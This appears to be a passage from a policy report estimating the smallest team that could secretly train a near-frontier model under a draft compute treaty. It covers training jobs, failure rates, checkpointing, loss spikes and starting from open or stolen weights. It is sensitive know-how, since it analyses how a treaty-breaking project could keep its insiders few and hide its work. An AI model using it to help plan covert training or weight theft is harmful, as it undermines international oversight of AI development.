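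Developers of large models still put effort into data. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion for a South Korean model with 250 billion parameters. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another South Korean model, with 688 billion parameters, trained on fewer but better tokens than its predecessor. Its developers found it competitive with leading open-weight models after about 8.5 trillion tokens, little more than half of what DeepSeek-V3 used. Neither team isolated the effect of data in these comparisons. But if 8.5 trillion good tokens are enough, the quality of the public collections is a bigger obstacle than their size.

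Patel and Han also left out synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, which DatologyAI used heavily for Trinity. A team that wants to work without such a partner would need to know how much worse a model becomes if it is trained only on data that anyone can download, but no experiment has measured this at Trinity's scale.

### Tacit knowledge

Some researchers doubt that even a complete recipe would let newcomers succeed. People who train models learn from failed runs which warning signs matter, which odd results point to a bug, and when to stop an expensive run. This is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and rarely write down. If training depends heavily on it, a secret project needs some of the few people who have done the work before.

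Hugging Face makes part of this case in its manual. Published reports, it says, "only show what worked", and leave out the late-night debugging and the subtle bugs. Its engineers had already trained several models when they began SmolLM3, yet an unexpected problem forced them to restart the main run after a trillion tokens. Their accounts show where the compute went:

| Purpose | Chip-hours | Share of total |
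|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 276,480 | 63% |
| More than 100 small experiments | 115,200 | 26% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 11% |

A perfect recipe would have spared Hugging Face the small experiments, which took about a quarter of the compute and probably a larger share of the thinking. It might not have prevented the restart, because a team can copy every setting correctly and still make a mistake in its own software. Somebody then has to notice that the model is worse than it should be and find out why.

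But much of this knowledge has now been written down. The manual explains how to run experiments, what to suspect first when something goes wrong, and how its writers tracked down their own mistakes. Olmo 3's logs and checkpoints, which anyone can download, partly replace an expert's sense of what a healthy run looks like. A team that repeats the run can compare its prediction error with Ai2's at each stage. If the two diverge, the team knows early that something is wrong and can load Ai2's checkpoint to help find the faulty part.

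A published recipe helps most when a team follows it exactly, but the best-documented one, Olmo 3, is for a simpler kind of model. Olmo 3 is not a mixture of experts, so a team cannot learn from its logs what a failing router looks like. When Trinity's routers failed, Arcee's engineers had to rely on their own judgement. Arcee has since published its repairs, which will help other teams fix the same fault but not new ones.

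Outside teams have tested single parts of published recipes, with mixed results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a test of Moonshot's attention method in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The models scored 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics with this method than with the similar one in Qwen3-Next, and AliceAI's developers adopted it. The published design worked for another team, though that team was able to run a careful comparison.

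*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-examined a reported improvement to Muon, the optimizer that Arcee borrowed from Moonshot, and found that the standard version would have done nearly as well with better settings. The small advantage that remained grew with the size of the model. Knowing which published results to trust is a large part of what experienced people contribute. A newcomer who believes every reported improvement will waste effort on some that do little, and one who tests them only on tiny models may reject some that would have helped.

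There is weaker evidence that newcomers can follow a whole recipe. Moonshot based K2 on DeepSeek-V3's architecture and released it about seven months after DeepSeek's model, but Moonshot was already a strong laboratory with its own data. Arcee was newer to pretraining but had experienced partners. Nobody seems to have published an attempt by newcomers to repeat a full recipe on the scale of Olmo 3. A government or foundation could arrange one by giving Ai2's release and 1,024 H100s to able engineers who have never pretrained a model, and counting how many of them it takes to match Ai2's scores. Each attempt would cost about $2.75 million in chip time, which is small compared with the harm that could result from basing a treaty on a wrong guess.

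## The jobs in a training run and how few people can do them

Until someone runs such a trial, the best way to estimate the smallest team size is to divide the work into jobs. A team with a complete recipe, public data and open software still has seven jobs to do. One person can do several of them, so the number of jobs is not the number of people needed.

### The seven jobs

Even with public collections, someone has to prepare the data by filtering, mixing and shuffling it. This takes little computing. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Japanese research group scored 24.5 billion web documents for educational value in about a day and a half on 128 chips. Deciding what to keep takes more thought, and small mistakes can disturb the run. Hugging Face found that its prediction error fluctuated because its software read long files in order, so one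 bad file could fill a whole batch. Most of this work comes before pretraining, although the Japanese group kept improving its data during the run and switched to a new mixture partway through.

The team also has to fit the recipe to its own chips and data. Someone has to test each departure from the published settings by training small models, because otherwise a bad choice shows up only in the full run. The team can reduce this work by changing less of the recipe. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a German model with about 30 billion parameters. Its developers used the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged and relied on Nvidia's experiments to justify it, but they still ran their own experiments on data. Most such experiments happen before the main run, but a team can also test a change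 in the data later by training from a saved checkpoint in a separate branch.

Distributed-training engineers make hundreds or thousands of chips work together. They also write kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip. Open software covers most needs, but Arcee's Lucas Atkins told Interconnects that there was no widely available version of the Muon optimizer for a run of that size, so Arcee had to work out how to add it. Mistakes can be very hard to notice. Hugging Face split the layers of SmolLM3 across pairs of chips, and a bug gave both chips in a pair the same random seed, so the two halves of a layer did not start from independent random numbers. The model kept improving and its error curve looked normal. After a trillion tokens, though, it performed worse than a predecessor little more than half its size, and the bug forced the restart. The engineers do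 most of their work before launch, but someone who understands the software has to be reachable until the run ends.

Cluster operators replace failed machines, restart the job and keep data flowing to the chips. Hugging Face's training of SmolLM3 slowed sharply within hours of launch because the shared storage was nearly full and had begun removing parts of the 24-terabyte dataset. The engineers copied the data onto every server. They also kept a spare server loaded with it, because filling a replacement took an hour and a half. Without an operator, expensive chips sit idle until somebody notices a failure. The job lasts as long as the cluster runs, and it gets harder the more often the hardware fails.

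Evaluation exposed the seed bug, which the error curve had not revealed. An evaluator chooses the tests, checks that the scoring software reproduces published results for known models, and compares each checkpoint with an earlier or similar run. The evaluator also talks to the model, which is how Hugging Face discovered that its own software had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) from the post-training data. A team needs an evaluator from the first small experiment to the last version, because otherwise it can finish on schedule without knowing that its model is much worse than it should be.

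Post-training requires someone to assemble worked examples, build tasks and scoring for reinforcement learning, and run the training on both. Assembling the examples can be a large job. Atkins put Arcee's set for Trinity Large at 230 billion tokens, while the company's largest earlier set had about 5 billion. A team that skips post-training has only a base model. Post-training comes after pretraining, but people can prepare for it during the weeks when the main run is going smoothly.

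Someone also has to decide whether to continue, change or stop the run. Arcee's launch post, which Interconnects quotes, describes waking up to find that "a job that costs real money is in a bad state" and having to choose whether to restart or rescue it. Other decisions are less urgent. When the planned schedule for Soofi S ended, Droste and colleagues judged that the curve was still steep enough to justify another 1.6 trillion tokens. They then tried a final stage of 0.3 trillion and discarded the result because it brought no clear improvement. This job takes few hours, but a bad run will continue if nobody does it, and it can come up at any point in the run.

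### What a copier can leave out

The seven jobs are a small part of what researchers at an AI company do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a fuller list, modelled on a US government database of occupations. It breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) names as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Epoch was describing companies at the frontier. A team that only copies can drop part of every category, roughly as follows:

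| Category | What a copier can drop | What a copier must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing research directions | Choosing a recipe, and deciding when to stop a run |
| Design | Inventing architectures and methods | Fitting the recipe to the cluster and the data |
| Build | Writing new training software | Adapting open software, preparing data and tests |
| Run | Serving the model to customers | Monitoring runs and keeping the cluster healthy |
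| Analyze | Explaining why a method works | Judging whether a checkpoint is as good as it should be |
| Communicate | Papers and announcements | Notes that let a colleague take over |

Copying a published recipe saves the most work under Decide and Design and the least under Run, because a team that knows exactly what to train still has to keep the machines working and notice when something goes wrong.

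A secret project could skip some work that open developers take seriously. Liu and colleagues rebuilt a well-known public dataset because its makers had used Meta's Llama 3 to help select the text, and Llama's licence imposes conditions. A government already breaking a treaty would probably download the original dataset instead of rebuilding it.

Epoch AI also rated how far AI had automated each task by June 2026, on a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch calls the ratings subjective and a first attempt. A rise from 1 to 4 saves hours, but the team can do without the skill only at 5. At 4, AI completes most of the task, but a person supervises and approves the result, so the team still needs somebody who understands the work. Even accurate ratings would not give a headcount, because some of the sixty tasks take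 minutes and others take months.

### Who did these jobs on real models

Contributor lists use much the same divisions. Ettinger and colleagues group Olmo 3's contributors under architecture, infrastructure and training, then post-training, data, and technical leadership. The groups can differ greatly in size. *Apertus*, the report on a Swiss open model (Chen, Foroutan and colleagues, 2025), credits 12 people with pretraining, 25 with pretraining data and 35 with post-training. A university project can split data and post-training work among many students, for example by language or kind of task, but a single pretraining run has less room for extra people. The data headcount is also a poor guide to the minimum, since the report marks only two of those 25 people as key contributors.

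Soofi S is the nearest of these projects to a pure copy, at least in its architecture and software. Droste and colleagues list nineteen people for the base model alone, including eleven core members, three technical leads and five other contributors. Four people ran the training job, analysed its stability and did emergency debugging. Nineteen is far more than the two or three people Hugging Face thinks pretraining needs, but the Soofi project was a consortium of a dozen institutions that also built German datasets. The list also omits the staff of Deutsche Telekom, which operated the cluster.

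The report on LLM-jp-4 lists 17 authors and divides the work into 11 roles. Takashi Kodama appears in 10 of them, and Kodama and Yusuke Oda together cover all 11. This is evidence that a few people can have all the necessary skills, even if a larger group shares the work. It doesn't prove that the two could have built the models alone, since someone listed under a role may have done only a small part of it. The models were also fairly small, and training each took less than the draft treaty's limit.

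### Three lower bounds

The amount of work sets one limit on how small a team can be. A project that takes W person-weeks and must finish in T weeks needs at least W/T people.

Skills also limit how small the team can be. S is the smallest number of people who can do every job between them. If the credits for LLM-jp-4 reflected real ability in each role, S for that project would be two.

Some jobs also need someone on duty day and night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person awake at a desk at all times takes 168/40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, which rounds up to five. Fewer people are needed if the person on duty can sleep next to a phone. R is the number of people needed to cover one such job.

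The team can be no smaller than the largest of the three:

N ≥ max(W/T, S, R)

where W/T is rounded up to a whole person.

As an example, take a team that copies a published mixture-of-experts model with public data and without AI agents. The amounts of work are invented:

| Job | When the team needs it | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Mostly before pretraining | 40 |
| Small experiments and configuration | Mostly before pretraining | 30 |
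| Distributed training and kernels | Mostly before pretraining, then on call | 50 |
| Cluster operation | Whenever the cluster is running | 30 |
| Evaluation | Throughout | 25 |
| Post-training | Mostly after pretraining | 75 |
| Decisions | Throughout | 10 |
| Total | | 260 |

For comparison, the thirteen people who worked daily at Arcee put in about 340 person-weeks over six months. They trained several models, but a partner handled most of the data, so 260 person-weeks for one model is plausible as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

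Suppose three people could cover all seven jobs, so S is 3. Suppose also that someone must be on call throughout the run and each person can take one week in four, so R is 4.

| Deadline | Work (W/T, rounded up) | Skills (S) | Cover (R) | Smallest possible team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 20 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| 26 weeks | 10 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 52 weeks | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 65 weeks | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
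| 104 weeks | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With a short deadline, the amount of work determines the size of the team, and doubling the time halves the number of people needed. Beyond 65 weeks, extra time no longer reduces the team, because the run needs a four-person rota however long the preparation takes. The team could shrink to three only by giving up the rota and accepting that a run that stops at midnight may not restart until morning. The range of skills required would then set the minimum team size from 87 weeks on. A government with plenty of chips might willingly lose some nights of computing so that one fewer person knows the secret.

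These are lower bounds. A real team would usually need more people, because the same group has to satisfy all three limits at once. If the post-training specialist cannot repair a broken run, four other people have to share the rota, so the team needs five. Work also comes in a fixed order, so some people wait while others are overloaded. A long deadline eases this and gives people time to learn a second job, which can lower S, but it also makes the finished model more outdated.

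### One or two generalists

People who have trained large models tend to give low numbers. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pretraining for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, thought that rebuilding GPT-4 would probably take only five to ten people, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. He pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, a model of similar ability, with a much smaller group by reusing work from the GPT-4.5 project. Daniel Selsam, another OpenAI researcher, added that knowing that someone else has done something makes it far easier. Both worked at a company with its own mature software and clusters, so outsiders would probably need more people. For post-training and other specialised work, Hugging Face would add a few more people to its two or three.

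Nothing in the list of jobs rules out one exceptional person doing them all, but 260 person-weeks of work would take one person five years and two people two and a half. A team that small is realistic only if something removes most of the hours, as AI agents might.

The case against such a team is that losing any one member could stall it. The LLM-jp-4 report names a single person under post-training methodology, so a long illness at the wrong moment could have held up that whole stage. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 10% chance of dropping out before the end. A team of three, each with a skill that the others lack, then has a 27% chance of losing an essential skill. If every job has a second person who can do it, the team has six members and the chance falls to 3%. At the made-up 1% chance that any one person exposes the project, the three extra people raise the risk of exposure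 from 3% to about 6%, and replacing anyone who drops out would add another insider. On these numbers, a sensible leader would choose six.

A lone engineer has nobody else to catch mistakes. Someone who misunderstands how the data should look will probably build the same misunderstanding into both the software and its test. AI agents may not solve this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that automation could leave fewer people to review more work, and that people who no longer do the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. They present these as possibilities and call for measurements of how often AI's errors get past human reviewers. They also note that better AI tools could make reviewing easier.

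Errors of judgement can be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 2,048 chips costs almost $100,000 a day, so the ten unstable days at the start of Arcee's big run would have cost about $1 million. A tired engineer can lose that much by letting a bad run go on too long, or by abandoning one that would have recovered. For a startup, reducing that risk is worth the salary of a second experienced person. A government that owns its chips would mostly lose time, which it may be able to spare, so it has less reason to add another insider.

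Two very able people might therefore have all the skills needed to copy a published model. But a project that relied on human engineers and wanted to finish in about a year would be taking a large risk with fewer than five or six people.

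## Hardware faults and unstable training

The worked example of a small team included a four-person rota because a training run can stop at any hour. Whether a project needs that rota depends on how often chips fail or training goes wrong, and on how much of the repair can be automated.

### Why one faulty chip stops the run

In each step of synchronous training, every chip processes its own share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results, and none can begin the next step until all have contributed. If one of 2,048 chips fails, the other 2,047 sit idle, and with ordinary software the whole job has to restart from the last checkpoint.

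A training job that crashes usually produces an error code, but a job can also hang without one, so the software has to check that training is still progressing. Arcee's software sent an alert if no training step finished within three minutes.

The next task is to find the faulty machine, which is hard because every chip appears to be stuck. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's method, in which software records which chips are waiting for which others and follows the chain to the one holding up the rest. In a test, Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and the software identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

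The team then swaps in a spare. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 60 servers with four more in reserve. Some faults don't require a spare. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance. It also cites a study of a 256-chip cluster where the share was 73%.

Finally, the job has to reconnect its chips and reload the checkpoint and data. How long this takes depends more on the software than on the number of chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports a median loading time of 31 minutes on a South Korean cluster that was training a 102-billion-parameter model on 480 Nvidia B200 chips. After a great deal of engineering, Meta cut a full restart to 10 minutes on about 98,000 chips.

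At that size even 10 minutes is too long, because Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes. It therefore built a system that keeps the healthy parts of the cluster training while the broken part recovers. A near-frontier project can do without this, since Salpekar and colleagues report that ordinary restarts kept a job on 32,000 chips productive 95 to 97% of the time.

### How often chips fail

If failures are independent, the time between them falls in proportion to the number of chips:

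M = m / n

M is the average number of hours between failures of the whole job, n is the number of chips, and m is the number of chip-hours per failure. Parts that seem very reliable cause frequent failures when used in large numbers. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a network link that fails once in five years. A cluster with 100,000 such links would lose one every 26 minutes.

The usual baseline for hardware faults is Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unplanned. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unplanned ones. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and automation handled the rest.

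That comes to one unplanned interruption per 50,000 chip-hours or so. At the same rate, a job on 2,048 chips, the size of Arcee's cluster, would stop about once a day, or 32 times in 33 days. Newer records give a range of answers:

| Record | Chip-hours per failure | Hours between failures on 2,048 chips | Failures in 33 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, unplanned interruptions | 50,700 | 25 | 32 |
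| Meta's job on 32,000 chips, all interruptions | 83,500 | 41 | 19 |
| Lablup's B200 cluster, times the cluster went down | 45,000 | 22 | 36 |
| Lablup's B200 cluster, all abnormal endings | 27,000 | 13 | 60 |

The figure for Meta's newer job assumes eight chips per server. It may be too optimistic for other clusters, because Meta had spent years removing bad machines and fixing known faults. Meta's estimate of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips implies a much higher rate, or 54 failures in the 33-day example.

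Both B200 rows cover the same cluster over roughly the same two months. The 23 abnormal endings include software crashes and some jobs that operators stopped themselves, while the 14 cluster outages are closer to a count of hardware faults. The count of 23 is more useful for staffing, because a stopped job needs restarting whatever the cause. With so few events, the difference between the B200s and the Llama 3 cluster could be partly chance. A fair correction to the example is 36 to 60 failures instead of 32. Arcee's even newer B300s had recurring faults that firmware updates gradually reduced, but Arcee has not published a count.

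Failures also cluster on a few bad machines, which the simple formula doesn't account for. *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes how Imbue, a small American company, set up 4,088 H100s in 511 servers. Imbue's rule of thumb for new hardware is that 3% of machines break each week, which would mean about 36 breakdowns in the 33-day example, but a few machines break repeatedly until someone repairs them properly. On Lablup's cluster, operators kept suspect servers out of the big job, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. A small team that removes its worst machines early can therefore expect fewer failures afterwards.

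### How often to save

A checkpoint limits the damage from a failure, but saving one interrupts training. Suppose a save takes δ hours and the team saves every T hours. Saving then uses a fraction δ/T of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 hours of work, so failures waste a fraction T/2M. The total is:

cost = δ/T + T/2M

The first term shrinks as T grows and the second one rises. The sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

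T = √(2δM)

On the B200 cluster, a save took about 18 seconds and the job failed every 56.2 hours, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The team saved every 134 minutes, which raised the time lost to saving and repeating work only from 1.3% to 2.2%. The time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so a cluster four times as large should save twice as often. On 2,048 chips with a failure every 13 hours, the best interval would be about 22 minutes if a save still took 18 seconds.

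The formula leaves out restart time, which is the same however often the team saves. In the same example, each failure would destroy 11 minutes of work on average, and reloading would take another 31 minutes. Even on the less favourable count of sixty failures, the team would lose 42 hours, or only about 5% of the run, provided that each restart begins at once.

Saving checkpoints can also cause failures. At Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, writing a 232-gigabyte checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model stopped training for almost 24 seconds (Foreman, 2026, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*). Writing it in the background cut the pause to about five seconds. But when 512 or more servers did this with no limit on how many wrote at once, the writes competed with the training traffic and crashed the job.

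### Faults that produce no error

Some faulty chips keep working but give wrong answers, which engineers call silent data corruption. Training continues, and the errors can spread into the model when the chips' adjustments to it are combined. Silent data corruption caused six of the 419 unplanned interruptions to Llama 3's training. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that it happened every week or two during the training of its Gemini models.

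Meta's later job on 32,000 chips had 37 interruptions from corrupted data and other numerical errors, about 5% of all its interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, but finding the cause took people several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped above ten million. The engineers worked out which server held those parameters and tested it. They also wrote a tool that runs the same short training job repeatedly on each server, with all randomness removed, and checks whether the results differ.

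At Meta's rate, a 33-day run on 2,048 chips would have about one such interruption. A small team can cope with that, but it needs somebody who can tell a broken chip from a flawed recipe. Simple precautions catch some faults sooner. The developers of Falcon, an open model, found that corrupted memory did not always produce an error code, so they started each run with large test calculations on every chip (*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023)).

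Some chips give correct results but run slowly, and the whole job slows to their pace. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 chips, in which 59% of large training jobs had this problem and finished about 35% late on average. The operators of the B200 cluster didn't measure the speed of each step, so they noticed slow servers only when one session ran more slowly than another. A slow chip can wait until morning, but a team that never checks for slow chips can lose more time to them than to crashes.

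### Loss spikes

A loss spike, a sudden jump in prediction error, can ruin a training run even when every chip works correctly. A high learning rate can cause one by making each update more likely to overshoot. Common optimizers can also make an update too big, because they scale it using a running average of recent adjustments, which lags behind when the adjustments suddenly grow. Overflow in low-precision arithmetic is another possible cause. When Argonne tried to train an 80-billion-parameter model, three optimizers failed within the first 14 steps, and Foreman attributes the failures to 16-bit arithmetic at that model's width. An unusual batch of data or a corrupted calculation can also cause a spike.

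To keep training stable, teams raise the learning rate slowly at the start and lower it if trouble persists. They also clip large adjustments, shrinking any that exceed a set limit. After a bad spike, they return to an earlier checkpoint and may skip the data that came just before the spike. They can also change the optimizer, though this may not help. Muon, which worked for Arcee and Moonshot, broke down after about 1.1 trillion tokens in one of Argonne's runs, while another optimizer stayed stable.

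Developers of large models have often reported mostly stable training. Meta saw few loss spikes when training Llama 3 405B and never had to intervene to correct the training. Falcon's developers counted nine spikes while training their two largest models. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also reports very few, despite aggressive learning rates.

The most detailed record, *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), is less reassuring. It describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). The largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and pretraining it on 15.1 trillion tokens took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the draft treaty's limit. The team kept clipping on throughout but still had to roll the model back 40 times. It counted 154 spikes on the path that led to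 the final model and another 222 in training that it later discarded.

Most of these spikes were harmless, and half of those on the final path in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer. A few recurred after restarts. Near step 199,555 the error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Software restarted the run from a checkpoint just before the jump, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again at almost the same place. Going back about 3,500 steps got the run past that point, but more spikes followed within a thousand steps. This time the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before restarting from an earlier one worked.

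The university's engineers had chosen not to prevent such loops. Every 30 minutes, their monitor checks the recent prediction error and restarts the run if it has stayed too high. If the run keeps failing at one point, an engineer decides how far back to restart it. This division of work is sensible but can be slow, since forty automatic restarts, one per check, would take about 20 hours. Engineers also get little warning of a spike, because the size of the adjustments gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before one.

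Some large runs need fewer rollbacks. The same university's 32-billion-parameter model, which is not a mixture of experts, took about twice as much compute and needed only 13. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 43, so size alone doesn't explain the number of rollbacks. The university suspects that keeping the learning rate at its peak for so long caused the spikes late in training. A team that picks a recipe with a record of stable runs can probably avoid much of this work, but not necessarily all of it. The K2-Horizon logs are public and unusually complete, while other developers may have had more trouble than their short summaries suggest.

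### Who has to be awake

Training runs have needed very different amounts of human help. Meta trained OPT-175B, released in 2022, on about 1,000 chips. According to Foreman's summary, the run needed 35 manual restarts in two months, and the team replaced more than 100 servers. *ReviveMoE* (2026) repeats a claim that failures took up 56% of that run's training time. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on about sixteen times as many chips, and that run needed significant manual work only three times.

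For a 33-day run on 2,048 chips, the OPT-175B record implies about 39 manual restarts, while the Llama 3 record implies a one-in-four chance of a single serious intervention. The two reports count slightly different things, since a quick manual restart might not qualify as a serious intervention, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. For Llama 3, Meta had built software that found faults, replaced servers and restarted the job without human help.

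Some smaller organisations still rely largely on people to restart training. Lablup examined 21 occasions in 2025 when training resumed after stopping. Automatic restarts had succeeded in four of them, and people had restarted the run in the other 17. The automatic recoveries took a median of 1.9 hours and the manual ones 3.3 hours, though some manual ones took up to 53 hours because training had stopped at night or on a weekend. These figures overstate the software's advantage, because it mostly solved the easy cases. Restarting doesn't help if the underlying problem remains, and in one case the system failed 30 times in a row.

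If the same share of the 60 failures in the 33-day example needs a person, the team will get about 49 calls, or ten a week, with about eight of those outside a normal 40-hour week. Nobody could handle that alone for long, so a rota of four makes sense. That is still easier than staffing a desk around the clock, which would take five people. With automation as good as Meta's, two people could alternate weeks and expect to be woken only rarely.

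A secret project might leave nights unstaffed to keep its team small, and the delay would be modest. If a third of the 49 calls came while everyone was asleep, and each waited four hours for somebody to wake up, the run would lose about 65 hours, or 8% of its length, and finish about three days late. It would lose more time if the team also took weekends off, or if a bad spike went unnoticed. A simple monitor like the one at the university in Abu Dhabi largely removes the risk of missing a spike.

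Much of the necessary software is public. Argonne's tools, which Foreman describes, restart a crashed process within seconds, replace a bad server within minutes, and resubmit the job when its time on the supercomputer runs out. They stop after two attempts that fail to complete even one training step, since the cause is then probably a mistake in the settings.

One Friday in May 2026, an Argonne run stopped producing output a little after 9 p.m. and gave no error. After 30 minutes, the software killed the job and replaced a server more or less at random, because it could not identify the faulty one. Training resumed without human intervention. The incident shows that an outside team can now download a good part of what Meta had to build, although it is only one case and a blind swap will often replace the wrong machine. AI agents that diagnose faults could further reduce calls to engineers.

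### Who runs the hardware

All these estimates assume a reasonably good cluster, and a small company may not get one. Yi Tay co-founded the startup Reka after working at Google, where engineers get their clusters ready-made. At Reka he had to rent from many suppliers, and he found some clusters "totally unusable", with failures every few hours, as Willison (2024), in *Training great LLMs entirely from ground zero in the wilderness*, quotes him. Ormazabal and colleagues, Tay among them, later published failure counts for four suppliers without naming them. The last column applies each rate to the 33-day example:

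| Supplier | Chips in use | Server failures per week | Failures in 33 days on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first weeks | 2,000 | 20 or more | 97 or more |
| A, later | 2,000 | 3 | 14 |
| B | 300 | 0.2 | 6 |
| C, first weeks | 100 | 30 or more | 2,900 or more |
| C, later | 300 | 3 | 97 |
| D | 300 | 2 | 64 |

The projections from small clusters are rough because a few bad servers can cause most of the failures. Supplier C had three failures a week whether Reka used 100 chips or 300, which fits that explanation. The figures are also from 2023 and 2024, so suppliers may have improved since. But failure rates vary so much between suppliers that the choice of supplier could easily matter more than the choice of chip. At supplier C's early rate, a 2,048-chip job would fail every 16 minutes, less than the half hour the B200 cluster needed to reload. The run would make almost no progress,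 even with more people on the rota.

Reka found that the best sign of a stable cluster was that earlier customers had used it for large training jobs. A secret project that builds a new cluster would have no earlier customers, so it would have to find the faults itself. This phase usually lasts days or weeks, so it adds more to the schedule than to the size of the core team, but it does require many people. About 10% of Imbue's servers failed to start at first, and technicians had to reseat internal cables in around a quarter of them. The network was also wired as eight separate pieces instead of one. Imbue's small team relied on staff from the data centre and from Dell, which made the servers.

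Technicians can replace cables without knowing what the cluster is for, but it is harder to keep the purpose from people who diagnose the training job itself. Five organisations ran the B200 cluster together: a telecoms company, the model's developer, Lablup, Nvidia and the maker of the storage system. When the full job first started, loading the data took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four servers had shown no problem. The partners had to compare records from the training software, the network and the storage to find the cause, and then cut the loading time to under eight minutes. A core team without such partners needs its own expert in each of these systems, or must show outsiders enough of the job for them to recognise it as a large training run.

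## Starting from open or stolen base weights

Chip failures and loss spikes do most of their damage during pretraining. A team can skip that stage by starting from weights that someone else has trained. If all it wants is a near-frontier model, it can download one. Further training matters only if the team wants a capability the downloaded model lacks, or is working after a ban has stopped new releases.

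### Four starting points

The starting weights determine how many of the seven jobs in a training run are left to do:

| Starting point | Jobs that disappear | Jobs that remain | Compute saved | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None | All seven | None | The team's own compute, data and skill |
| Open base model | Most data preparation and small experiments, and the long pretraining run | Post-training, evaluation, decisions, and running a smaller cluster | All of pretraining | The base model's size and knowledge, which further training can stretch |
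| Open finished model | The same, plus most post-training | Evaluation, and training in whatever the model lacks | Nearly everything | At first, the level of the best open models |
| Stolen closed weights | Much the same as for an open model | The same, plus rebuilding the software and carrying out the theft | Nearly everything | At first, the frontier on the day of the theft |

The saving in labour is harder to estimate. The earlier example of a team copying a published model assumed 260 person-weeks of work from random weights. The figures for the other two starting points below are equally invented, but they show roughly where the savings would fall:

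| Job | Random weights | Open base model | Open finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Small experiments and configuration | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Distributed training and kernels | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| Cluster operation | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Evaluation | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Post-training | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Decisions | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total person-weeks | 260 | 155 | 75 |

To finish in six months, a team starting from random weights would need ten people for the workload alone, compared with six if it started from an open base model and three if it started from a finished one. Covering nights also gets easier, since a job on 512 chips fails about a quarter as often as one on 2,048. But starting from a base model doesn't reduce the post-training work, so its share of the total rises from under a third to almost half.

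### Training someone else's model further

A team can improve a base model through continued pretraining, which means training it further to predict the next token on new text, usually about one subject. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, did this with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor used most of the compute for this stage on text that was mostly code, in sequences of 32,000 tokens. It then trained the model on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, and briefly on worked examples, before starting reinforcement learning.

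Cursor also tested whether the extra pretraining was worthwhile. It trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also scored higher after reinforcement learning.

The compute that Cursor inherited was large. K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as its predecessor K2, the rule for pretraining compute gives:

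6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is three times the draft treaty's limit, and Cursor did not have to run any of it.

The main risk of continued pretraining is that the model loses old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters are used for many tasks, so adjusting them to predict code can make the model worse at chemistry, for example. Teams usually limit the loss by keeping the learning rate low and mixing text similar to the original training data into the new data. A team working from open weights seldom has the original data, so it has to approximate it with public datasets. It also needs an evaluator to test abilities that the training wasn't meant to change. Cursor published only coding scores for Composer 2, and these don't measure whether the model got worse at anything else.

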